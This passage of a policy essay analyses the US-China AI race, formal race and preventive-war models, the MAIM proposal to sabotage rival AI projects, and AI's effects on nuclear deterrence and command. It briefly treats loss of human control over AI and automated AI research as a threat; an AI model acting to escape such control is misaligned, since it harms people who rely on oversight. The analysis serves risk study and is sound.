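On balance, the controls seem to limit computing power. They are much less convincing as a way to prevent war, because that depends on how Washington uses the time they provide, and so far it has used little of it to slow down.

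### Is it an arms race?

Most scholars seem to share Kania's objection to the phrase "arms race". Hatz reviewed 43 works on lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology and found that scholars tend to reject the phrase for the competition as a whole because AI has so many civilian uses. Many call it a "technology race" instead.

In a 2021 article, "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory", CNAS analyst Paul Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, which involves abnormally fast growth in military spending or forces. But Scharre also warned that countries that believed they were in an arms race might cut corners on testing.

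When one country builds more missiles, the other is usually less safe, but both can benefit when one uses AI to find a new drug. The parties to a treaty limiting missiles can count them, whereas nobody can count how much AI a country has.

Still, a technology race can contain an arms race, as scholars in Hatz's review accept. The PLA and the Pentagon are both buying target-finding software and large numbers of cheap drones, and each watches what the other buys. That part of the competition may fairly be called an arms race, though it accounts for a small share of the total spending.

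### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, raises a different objection in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. He argues that China has not joined American companies in racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can, and then superintelligence, because its strategy gives priority to long-term development. In a longer 2025 paper, he called the story of a race for decisive advantage "the most dangerous fiction", because believing it may lead Americans to start the race they fear.

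Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how technology companies spread the story through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety rules, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Many people who say this stand to gain from lighter regulation or more government support. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false.

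Independent evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Congress that Chinese policymakers' goal was not AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). The Chinese government's targets for AI adoption also fit this account. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders were playing down their chances of catching up, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

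The best reply is that China can be racing for AI leadership without racing for superintelligence. Chan's testimony also describes a Chinese push at every level of AI, from chips to applications. The State Council and some PLA officers have spoken openly about getting ahead of other countries. American leaders talk the same way. Trump wants global dominance in AI, and BIS describes the United States as the "global leader" in superintelligence.

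China's interest in the most advanced systems may also be growing. The government promised to explore general AI in its five-year plan of March 2026, which came after Ó hÉigeartaigh's longer paper. That promise is far short of a crash programme, but it is now harder to defend the claim that China has no interest at all in AGI.

So Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Americans have exaggerated a Chinese sprint to superintelligence. But there is good evidence of an AI race in the broader sense that each government wants its country to lead and each side's choices affect the other's. For example, when Washington restricts chip exports, Beijing spends more on making its own chips.

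### What race talk does to American regulation

The story of an AI race with China has affected American politics, whether or not it is accurate. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The measure did not become law.

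Vice President Vance told a Paris summit that year that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry". OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that winning the race matters and asks whether deregulation would help. The case for deregulation assumes that it would produce a lasting lead, that the rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed would make the country safer. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. Any lead gained by dropping a safety rule might vanish within a year, since the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

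That point is weaker than it was in 2025, because the newest tests show a wider gap and the government is trying to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. But Abiri's argument about safety does not depend on the size of the gap. An American company that releases a model it can't control endangers Americans even if China is years behind.

Race talk has not made American politicians oppose all regulation, either. The rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad runs to 132 pages.

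## Theory: why rivals in a race take risks

American politicians who would drop safety rules to stay ahead of China face a trade-off between speed and safety, which researchers have modeled mathematically since at least 2013. The models can't show how likely a war is, because nobody knows the right numbers to use. But they help researchers work out what would have to be true for a race to be dangerous, and what would make it safer.

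### Cutting corners to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.4, its AI has a 40 per cent chance of working and a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

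A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so a team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. The leader chooses safety *s*, and enmity is *e*. The team behind can let the leader win, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − *g* and overtake, which is worth about *s* − *g*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

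*s* − *g* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *g* / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *g* / *e*, capped at 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, its rival would expect to gain 0.3 by letting it win and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. Either halving the enmity to 0.25 or doubling the gap to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

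In this model, a disaster is an accident with a powerful AI, not a war. But the same reasoning applies to a navy that skips tests on its target-recognition software because it fears a rival will field a similar system first. If the software then mistakes a ferry for a warship during a crisis, the accident could start a war.

### When it helps to know less

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. For two bitter rivals, with enmity of 1 and capabilities that could each be anything from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give the following results.

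| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 per cent |
| Only its own capability | 33 per cent |
| Both capabilities | 42 per cent |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team usually wins only when its rival is weak too. If both teams also know each other's capability, the leader takes large risks whenever the race is close, even if both teams are strong. The order of the last two rows can reverse when enmity is low and capability matters less.

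More competitors also increase the risk when capabilities are public. With five teams instead of two, the 42 per cent in the table rises to 67 per cent, because the gap between the top two is usually smaller.

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its version, a state that is ahead by some margin wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × margin)), where *m* is a number called decisiveness. A margin of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6, and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

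More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a state gains little by skipping a safety test if luck will probably settle the race. Luck also changes how information affects risk. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge reduces risk because a state that learns it is far behind competes less. The 2013 result is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

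The US-China race is partly public. Anyone can test a Chinese language model and estimate how many months it is behind American ones, but neither military can test the other's target-recognition software. Revealing more may or may not help, depending on how decisive the race is, and nobody can measure that. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments think a race is more decisive when they expect fast and certain progress, so hype about AI could make them less careful even if the hype is wrong.

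Three of their other results are relevant to China and the United States. The first is that risk rises when the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This assumption is realistic because companies release powerful AI models long before anyone has won.

They also assumed that democracies care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do, and found that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. An American official who thinks China is careless therefore has a reason to take less care, even if that belief is mistaken.

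The third result is that states take less care when enmity is higher. Enmity depends partly on how much a state would lose by coming second, so two bitter rivals may still take care if the winner would gain only a slightly better fighter jet.

### Whether a bigger lead or a worse disaster brings caution

The simplest model implies that a larger American lead would make the race safer, which is part of the case for export controls. In later work, the effect depends on how hostile the rivals are to each other. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if they are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind will wait to use a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford and others found that a larger gap means more risk when rivals are very hostile. A government that thinks losing would be unbearable may gamble on an unsafe system because it can't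 win with a safe one. Export controls would then make the race safer only if Chinese leaders believe they could live with an American victory.

Models of AI races differ on whether the prospect of a worse disaster makes states more cautious. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the severity of the catastrophe has no effect on when it deploys its AI. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the winner's caution makes a disaster less likely, so states take more care when a disaster would be worse.

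*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how much they must stand to lose from racing before pausing is in their own interest. In an invented example, each state gets 6 if both pause. A state that races while the other pauses gets 10 if its AI works and nothing if there is a disaster. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 8 on average, so a state would race even if it were certain that the other would pause. This meets half the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does.

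With a 50 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone is worth only 5. Each state would now prefer to pause as long as the other does too, though it may still race if it expects to be left behind. This situation, called a trust dilemma, arises once the chance of disaster passes 40 per cent. Inspections can be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma because neither side wants to cheat, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits the researchers Katzke and Futerman with the argument that the real race is a trust dilemma, since it raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control over AI.

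American and Chinese leaders may disagree about which dilemma they are in. If one government puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and the other at 50, only the second would gladly pause.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

None of these models includes a decision to attack, so they don't cover preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Political scientists often explain preventive war with bargaining models, in which two states would rather divide something than fight over it but can't trust each other to stick to the division.

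Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing influence over a region. That influence is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it for good, and each side loses 0.1 from the war. A is in decline. This year it would win a war 70 per cent of the time, so a war now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A.

To prevent the war, B can give A the whole region this year, which is worth 1. But next year B will be stronger and will offer A only what A could expect to get by fighting then, which is A's chance of victory next year minus 0.1 for the losses from fighting.

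| A's chance of victory next year | Value to A of war now | Most that A can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | No concession this year is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | Peace, if A gets at least 0.9 this year |

In the first row, B would promise A a bigger share next year, but A has no reason to believe the promise, because B could break it once it was stronger. The two go to war even though both know the odds exactly. In this example, peace is possible only if A's chance of victory stays at 0.4 or above next year. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 work as the classic statement of this commitment problem.

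The main theoretical reason to fear a fast race is that if AI changes the military balance within a year, the rising state may be unable to offer enough today to compensate its declining rival. When the balance changes slowly, the declining state loses only a little each year, and the rising state can compensate it.

But a state may fight even over a gradual decline if it looks far enough ahead and expects the decline to continue. Suppose the example has a third year, and A's chances fall from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3. War in the first year is then worth 2.0 to A, while peace is worth at most 1.9.

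The example also assumes that A sees its decline coming, that B can't slow its own rise, and that victory settles the matter permanently. For the United States and China, its most doubtful assumption is that the losses from war are small. If the loss is 0.5 instead of 0.1, fighting now is worth only 0.9 to A, and B can prevent war by giving A everything this year. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost any region.

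That argument for peace fails if a state expects to lose much more than influence over a region. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when the United States uses an AI-enabled advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that expected trampling might risk nuclear war to prevent it, much as it would to stop an invasion. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make such dominance possible, but this kind of war depends on whether the other government believes it will.

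*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons why a preventive war over AI may not happen. Leaders have never seen a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. Building AI also looks harmless to most people, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power to stop it.

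In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a Soviet gain, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. An AI race also makes the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war believing they would win.

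Besides preventive war, the other two risks in the title are that a rival overtakes the country that started the race and that people lose control of the AI altogether. Loss of control would be a defeat for both countries, so Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to pursue.

Reducing either of the first two risks increases the other. A country that slows down to reassure its rival is easier to overtake, but speeding up gives the rival more reason to attack.

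### Threatening to disable the rival's AI

In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the fear of an attack to keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other.

1. Each government watches for a rival project that could lead to overwhelming power. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and build better AI systems.
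2. If it sees one, it sabotages the project. It starts with covert sabotage and can escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats to things unrelated to AI.
3. Each government expects the other to do this, so neither makes a serious bid for dominance.
4. To avoid misunderstandings, the two explain what would provoke them, avoid making their data centres too hard to attack, and agree on inspections.

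Under MAIM, a government attacks before its rival has used its AI against anyone, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack. The proposal would therefore make limited preventive attacks an accepted part of relations between nuclear powers, in the hope of avoiding a larger preventive war.

Critics doubted that either side could tell when to attack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questioned the assumption that great powers would recognise the threshold of superintelligence before a rival crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raised a similar objection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, added in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers, who know more than a foreign spy would, can't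 predict how good their next model will be. It also noted that a model can improve a lot after its main training has ended.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that leading AI projects are easy to spy on. Their data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, and most AI companies have poor security. This argument is convincing about finding the data centres, but less so about learning what happens inside them. Epoch AI could use photographs of cooling units to estimate how many chips Huawei had in Inner Mongolia, but the photographs could not show whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new AI.

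Inspections would help, but MIRI thinks the argument for them is circular. A government is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't make a precise threat until it learns from inspections what its rival is doing.

### Red lines and what comes after them

Even with good intelligence, a government has to decide what counts as crossing a red line. MIRI argues that fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late that a rival might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. A developer could also approach it gradually. If AI does 60 per cent of a company's research this year and 65 per cent next year, neither level is an obvious reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun, since AI agents are now crucial to AI engineering.

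Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have superintelligence arriving months or years after research is automated, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would recognise taking down a power grid as an attack, whereas automating research is ordinary business for an AI company, so a vague red line there is more likely to lead to a mistake.

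Sabotage may also be too weak a punishment. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, pointed out that a government loses its AI project whether it obeys the threat and halts the project or ignores the threat and has the project sabotaged. If sabotage succeeded 80 per cent of the time, a government that carried on would still have a 20 per cent chance of keeping its project, so a very ambitious one might well do so.

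MIRI expects sabotage to cause delays at most. Engineers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The attacker would then have to threaten something worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A strike on Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, for example, would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory.

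Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A government that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows it down, and it may choose less alarming methods of research. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk, others will know its intentions and can consider "sober next steps". This reply partly supports the critics, because the steps left after sabotage fails are violent.

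They also defend MAIM more generally by arguing that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without it. Governments will want to sabotage threatening projects anyway, so it is better if they discuss it first. This is persuasive if superintelligence would give one country total power. But in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when their AI is only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a short lead into a huge one.

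If Wildeford and Delaney are right, MAIM could create a danger that would otherwise be small. To make its threats credible, each side would have to prepare in peacetime to attack the other's data centres. A Chinese official who found American malware in a Chinese data centre couldn't easily tell whether it was there to deter a bid for superintelligence or to prepare for a war over Taiwan.

Some critics prefer other ways to calm the fear of losing. MIRI would set red lines much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which are easier to detect and stop, though this would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. This conflicts with MAIM, which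 asks states to leave their AI projects vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not trample them even if it could. In the bargaining example, B would need a believable way to promise A a larger share next year. A expects a share of only 0.2 next year, when its chance of victory falls to 0.3. If B gave A the whole region this year and firmly guaranteed it 0.3 next year, that would be just enough to prevent the war.

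But an aggressive government would make the same promise. Countries often show that they are serious by accepting a loss, such as spending money on a joint project. Patell and Guest argue that this would not work here, because an aggressive United States would accept the loss too. It would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, since it could dominate everyone afterwards. The promise has to make aggression itself impossible or leave the aggressor worse off.

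Public promises do this only weakly. A president who breaks one may lose votes and allies, but American voters might not mind, and a country with overwhelming power might not care much about its allies. The people in charge can also be replaced, or having so much power can change them.

One of the more speculative proposals is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked a rival. The United States might retake the chips by force, but it would have to hit the host and the rival at the same time.

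Another is to build AI that refuses to help with an attack on another country's sovereignty. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that there was no secret model without the restriction. Special chips might eventually help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a tamper-resistant part that proves to outsiders how their owner has used them. Inspectors could look for sabotaged chips by examining one in every thousand, which would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one if a manufacturer slipped 1,000 into the supply.

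Washington could take smaller steps now. It could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, adopt a policy against first strikes with AI-derived weapons, and stop withholding information about secret AI weapons programmes from most members of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest also suggest updating Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but warn that rivals might take this as a sign that the United States had made a breakthrough.

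Because rivals are uncertain, such steps may be enough even if they do not prove that the United States is harmless. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI could give a country total dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 30 per cent chance that it would then trample China. Together these make a 7.5 per cent chance that China is trampled. If the steps cut the last figure to 10 per cent, the total would fall to 2.5 per cent, which might keep Beijing from starting a very destructive war.

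### Governments or companies

Most of these models treat the United States as a single decision-maker, although American companies build its most powerful AI. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety depends on the gap between the top two teams, which may both be American. If two companies in California are a few weeks apart, widening the country's lead over China would not make either more careful. They would cut corners even if China had no AI, which supports the sceptics who think commercial competition explains most of the hurry.

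Enmity could also be lower between companies than between governments. A company that comes second may lose customers, but it doesn't usually expect its rival to conquer it. However, a company facing bankruptcy may care about little except winning.

In the models of preventive war and sabotage, it makes more sense to focus on governments, because they control the weapons. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a private company's program, as a sign of American state power. China could therefore respond to a company's breakthrough as if the US government had made it, even if US officials had no advance knowledge of it. MIRI adds that governments may let companies race ahead because they fear that any interference would make them lose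 the lead.

The race models also assume that a team gives up speed for every bit of safety it adds, but a military needs reliable weapons, and some safety tests make a weapon more useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's budget in advance and assume that both sides agree on how decisive the race is. The states in their model make each choice only once, while the United States and China deal with each other for decades and can each respond to the other's restraint by showing restraint too.

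## Theory: what AI could do to nuclear deterrence

The models of racing and preventive war leave out fear of retaliation, the main reason nuclear powers avoid attacking each other. AI could weaken that fear by helping one country destroy another's nuclear weapons or cut that country's leaders off from them. Even if the weapons stayed safe from attack, AI could make a mistaken launch more likely.

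*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a deliberate first strike would pay. Suppose the strike has a probability π of disarming the rival. Success brings a prize worth V, failure brings retaliation that does damage D, and the strike itself costs I. Striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

Suppose we leave out I and assume that retaliation would destroy ten of the attacker's cities. If π is 0.5, the prize must be worth ten cities to the attacker to justify attacking. If π is 0.9, it must be worth a little over one city, and if π is 0.99, about a tenth of one. Even a 10 per cent chance of failure therefore rules out attacking for nearly anything a government could want.

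The formula assumes that a state is safe if it waits, but in a crisis the state may fear that its rival is about to strike. If it puts the chance of an attack at *q* and expects the attack to do as much damage as retaliation would, striking first is less risky than waiting whenever *q* is greater than 1 − π. This is true even if there is no prize. When π is 0.9, for example, an estimated 11 per cent chance of attack is enough to make striking first less risky.

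### China's arsenal and its pledge

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that keeps such a promise has to absorb a nuclear attack before it can respond in kind, so it needs weapons that will survive one. China relied for decades on a small arsenal that was hard to find. In a December 2025 report, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States has several thousand warheads.

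American planners don't rely on China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, because China could break it without notice. China is also building satellites and radars that would let it fire after detecting an attack but before the enemy's missiles land. Its leaders could call that retaliation, but a false alarm could then lead China to break the pledge by firing first.

The United States and China each worry about the other's plans. According to a 2026 project outline from Perry World House, American concern about China's build-up was one obstacle to extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired that February. In July China tested a missile over the Pacific for only the third time. President Trump announced Golden Dome, a large expansion of American air and missile defences, in January 2025.

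### Finding and destroying the weapons

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today. An attacker doesn't know where all the enemy's mobile launchers and submarines are, and its missiles aren't fast and precise enough to destroy every silo before the missiles inside are launched. The article warns that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

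Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how the search might work. Drones would watch mobile launchers for long periods, and software would combine their images with other intelligence almost as soon as it arrived. At sea, sensors in narrow passages would detect submarines heading for the open ocean, and AI would suggest where to look next.

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each. An attacker destroys each launcher with the same probability, independently of the others. The last column adds defences that stop 80 per cent of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers.

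| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers left on average | Chance that none is left | Chance that no missile gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 | 0.003 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 5 | 0.6 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent | 82 per cent |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has almost no chance of destroying all 100. If the chance per launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent (0.99^100), as the bottom row shows. The missile defences then raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation to 82 per cent.

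These figures assume that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others'. That is doubtful with AI, because the same software would be looking for all of them. Suppose all 100 launchers use the same camouflage and the software has a 90 per cent chance of seeing through it. Ten launchers still survive on average, but there is now a 90 per cent chance that none survives and a 10 per cent chance that all do. Complete success goes from almost impossible to likely, but failure would be far worse for the attacker. The launchers' chances of survival can also be linked in a way that helps the defender, since the first explosion would warn the other crews to move.

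An attacker also has to hit what it finds. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 30 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrives. Horowitz points out that the attacker would have to follow every launcher at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and strike before the launchers moved. Decoys make this harder. If China placed 1,000 dummies among 100 real launchers and the software mistook only a tenth of the dummies for real launchers, the attacker would have to hit 200 targets instead of 100. Silos are easy to find, but thick concrete protects them, and better image recognition does not weaken that protection.

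Submarines are even harder to track. An underwater drone that followed one would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time on a small power supply, and it could hardly communicate while submerged. Horowitz notes that Chinese submarines are more exposed than most because they have to pass through known chokepoints, but even watching those chokepoints would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as AI. China can also keep its submarines near its own coast if their missiles have enough range.

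These objections are strong now, but whether they stay strong depends on how fast technology changes. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could advance science faster than governments can repair their deterrents. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. But an attacker would also need years to put thousands of sensors in the sea, and Perry World House argues that militaries absorb AI slowly. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. Experts have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, AI researchers expected, on average, to wait about 45 years for a program that could do mathematical research, and such programs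 arrived within ten.

The best objection is that very few surviving weapons may be enough to deter a first strike. An American president would have to be almost certain of destroying China's arsenal before attacking, so China can deter an attack by preserving some doubt. If one submarine with a dozen missiles escaped, the United States could lose several cities.

China can restore that doubt by building more launchers. If an American strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that it destroys them all is 37 per cent with 100 launchers, 13 per cent with 200 and 2 per cent with 400. Better American sensors and missile defences would therefore give China a reason to build more, and the United States may see the extra launchers as an attempt to match its own arsenal. In this case AI damages arms-race stability well before it makes a disarming strike possible.

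### Cutting the links to the weapons

A missile that survives an attack is useless if nobody can order its launch. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* divides nuclear command into five functions: looking after the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and carrying out the decision. An attacker that disrupted the last three might prevent retaliation without finding any of the defender's submarines.

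Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, thought swarms of small drones could do some of this. Each drone would carry a few hundred grams of explosive, too little to destroy a bunker but enough to damage an antenna, sensor or air intake, or to kill a leader. Larger aircraft could carry the drones close to their targets. Altmann and Sauer conceded that an attacker might have little confidence in such a strike, but expected the possibility of one to be enough to make nuclear rivals more nervous.

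AI could also attack through computer networks. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) collects and translates Chinese writings on the subject for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. One writer foresees a "new trinity" of AI, cyber and nuclear systems, in which autonomous software searches a rival's command network for flaws while hiding its own. But the same writer expects AI to help command networks resist attacks and recover from them. An attacker also risks discovery if it rehearses on the real network, and a flaw it found earlier may be gone by the time it attacks.

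A more likely problem is that the attacker hits nuclear command by accident. Conventional and nuclear forces often share radars, satellites and communications, and China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to bring nuclear command into the system it is building to connect all its forces, and AI is central to how that system will interpret information.

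In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to destroy the radars and launchers that China was using against American ships. AI would make these attacks faster and more thorough, but it wouldn't show either side what the other intended. Suppose target-recognition software identifies a DF-26 launcher and a nearby communications centre, and drones destroy both. American officers believe they have stopped an attack on an aircraft carrier. Chinese officials see that they have lost a nuclear-capable missile and part of the network that would carry a launch order, and they can't tell whether more strikes are coming.

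SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that AI can increase nuclear danger even when it isn't used in nuclear weapons systems. Separating China's nuclear and conventional forces would help, but it would also show the United States which launchers to look for in a nuclear first strike, so China may prefer to keep them mixed.

### Forces that react faster than leaders

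Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two militaries' drone swarms operate close together. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a delay could mean losing the drones. The software might mistake the sun's reflection for a rocket flame and open fire. Neither military can test for this properly in advance, because neither has the other's software.

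They compare it to trading algorithms. In 2011 the programs of two booksellers on Amazon kept reacting to each other's prices until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Interacting drones could behave similarly. Suppose each side's software answers any move within two seconds by sending 10 per cent more drones than the other side has just sent. If the first move involved ten drones, each side would be sending more than 100 at a time in under a minute.

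Nobody bought the textbook, and a seller eventually intervened. Stock exchanges automatically suspend trading when prices fall too fast. No authority above the United States and China could suspend a battle. Each could program its drones to pause, but a side that paused alone might lose.

Even if drones fight a battle very quickly, leaders can still take hours to decide on a nuclear launch, unless they expect to lose the ability to decide. Horowitz also notes that countries already allow for conventional defeat in their nuclear plans, so losing a conventional war quickly need not undermine deterrence. The more serious danger is that governments change those plans beforehand because they fear a fast war. A government may decide to launch on warning, before enemy missiles arrive, or allow local commanders to fire nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the capital.

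China has traditionally kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which makes a hasty launch difficult. If its leaders come to expect the decisive strikes in the first hour of a war, they have a reason to give up that precaution. Its forces could then more easily fire on a false alarm, even though its no-first-use pledge would not have changed.

Chinese leaders might also be more willing to attack Taiwan if they thought AI would bring victory before the United States could respond. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) describes five pathways to danger. The first is that many separate improvements could together give China a military edge. The other four concern decisions and information, uncrewed weapons, surveillance, and command and communications.

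Secure nuclear forces would not necessarily prevent smaller conflicts. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* applies the old idea that rivals who are confident of avoiding nuclear war may feel freer to start smaller wars. It uses fictional scenarios to argue that AI-enabled weapons reduce human control over such wars and make them harder to contain. The scenarios can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

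Both countries have to think about what the losing side would do. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation in a conventional war, according to Perry World House. A Chinese writer in Su and Yuan's collection predicts that a country facing defeat in an AI-driven war would be tempted to use tactical nuclear weapons.

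### False alarms and misplaced trust

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged the warning false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system did not use machine learning, but the incident shows the value of having a person who is willing to reject a computer's warning.

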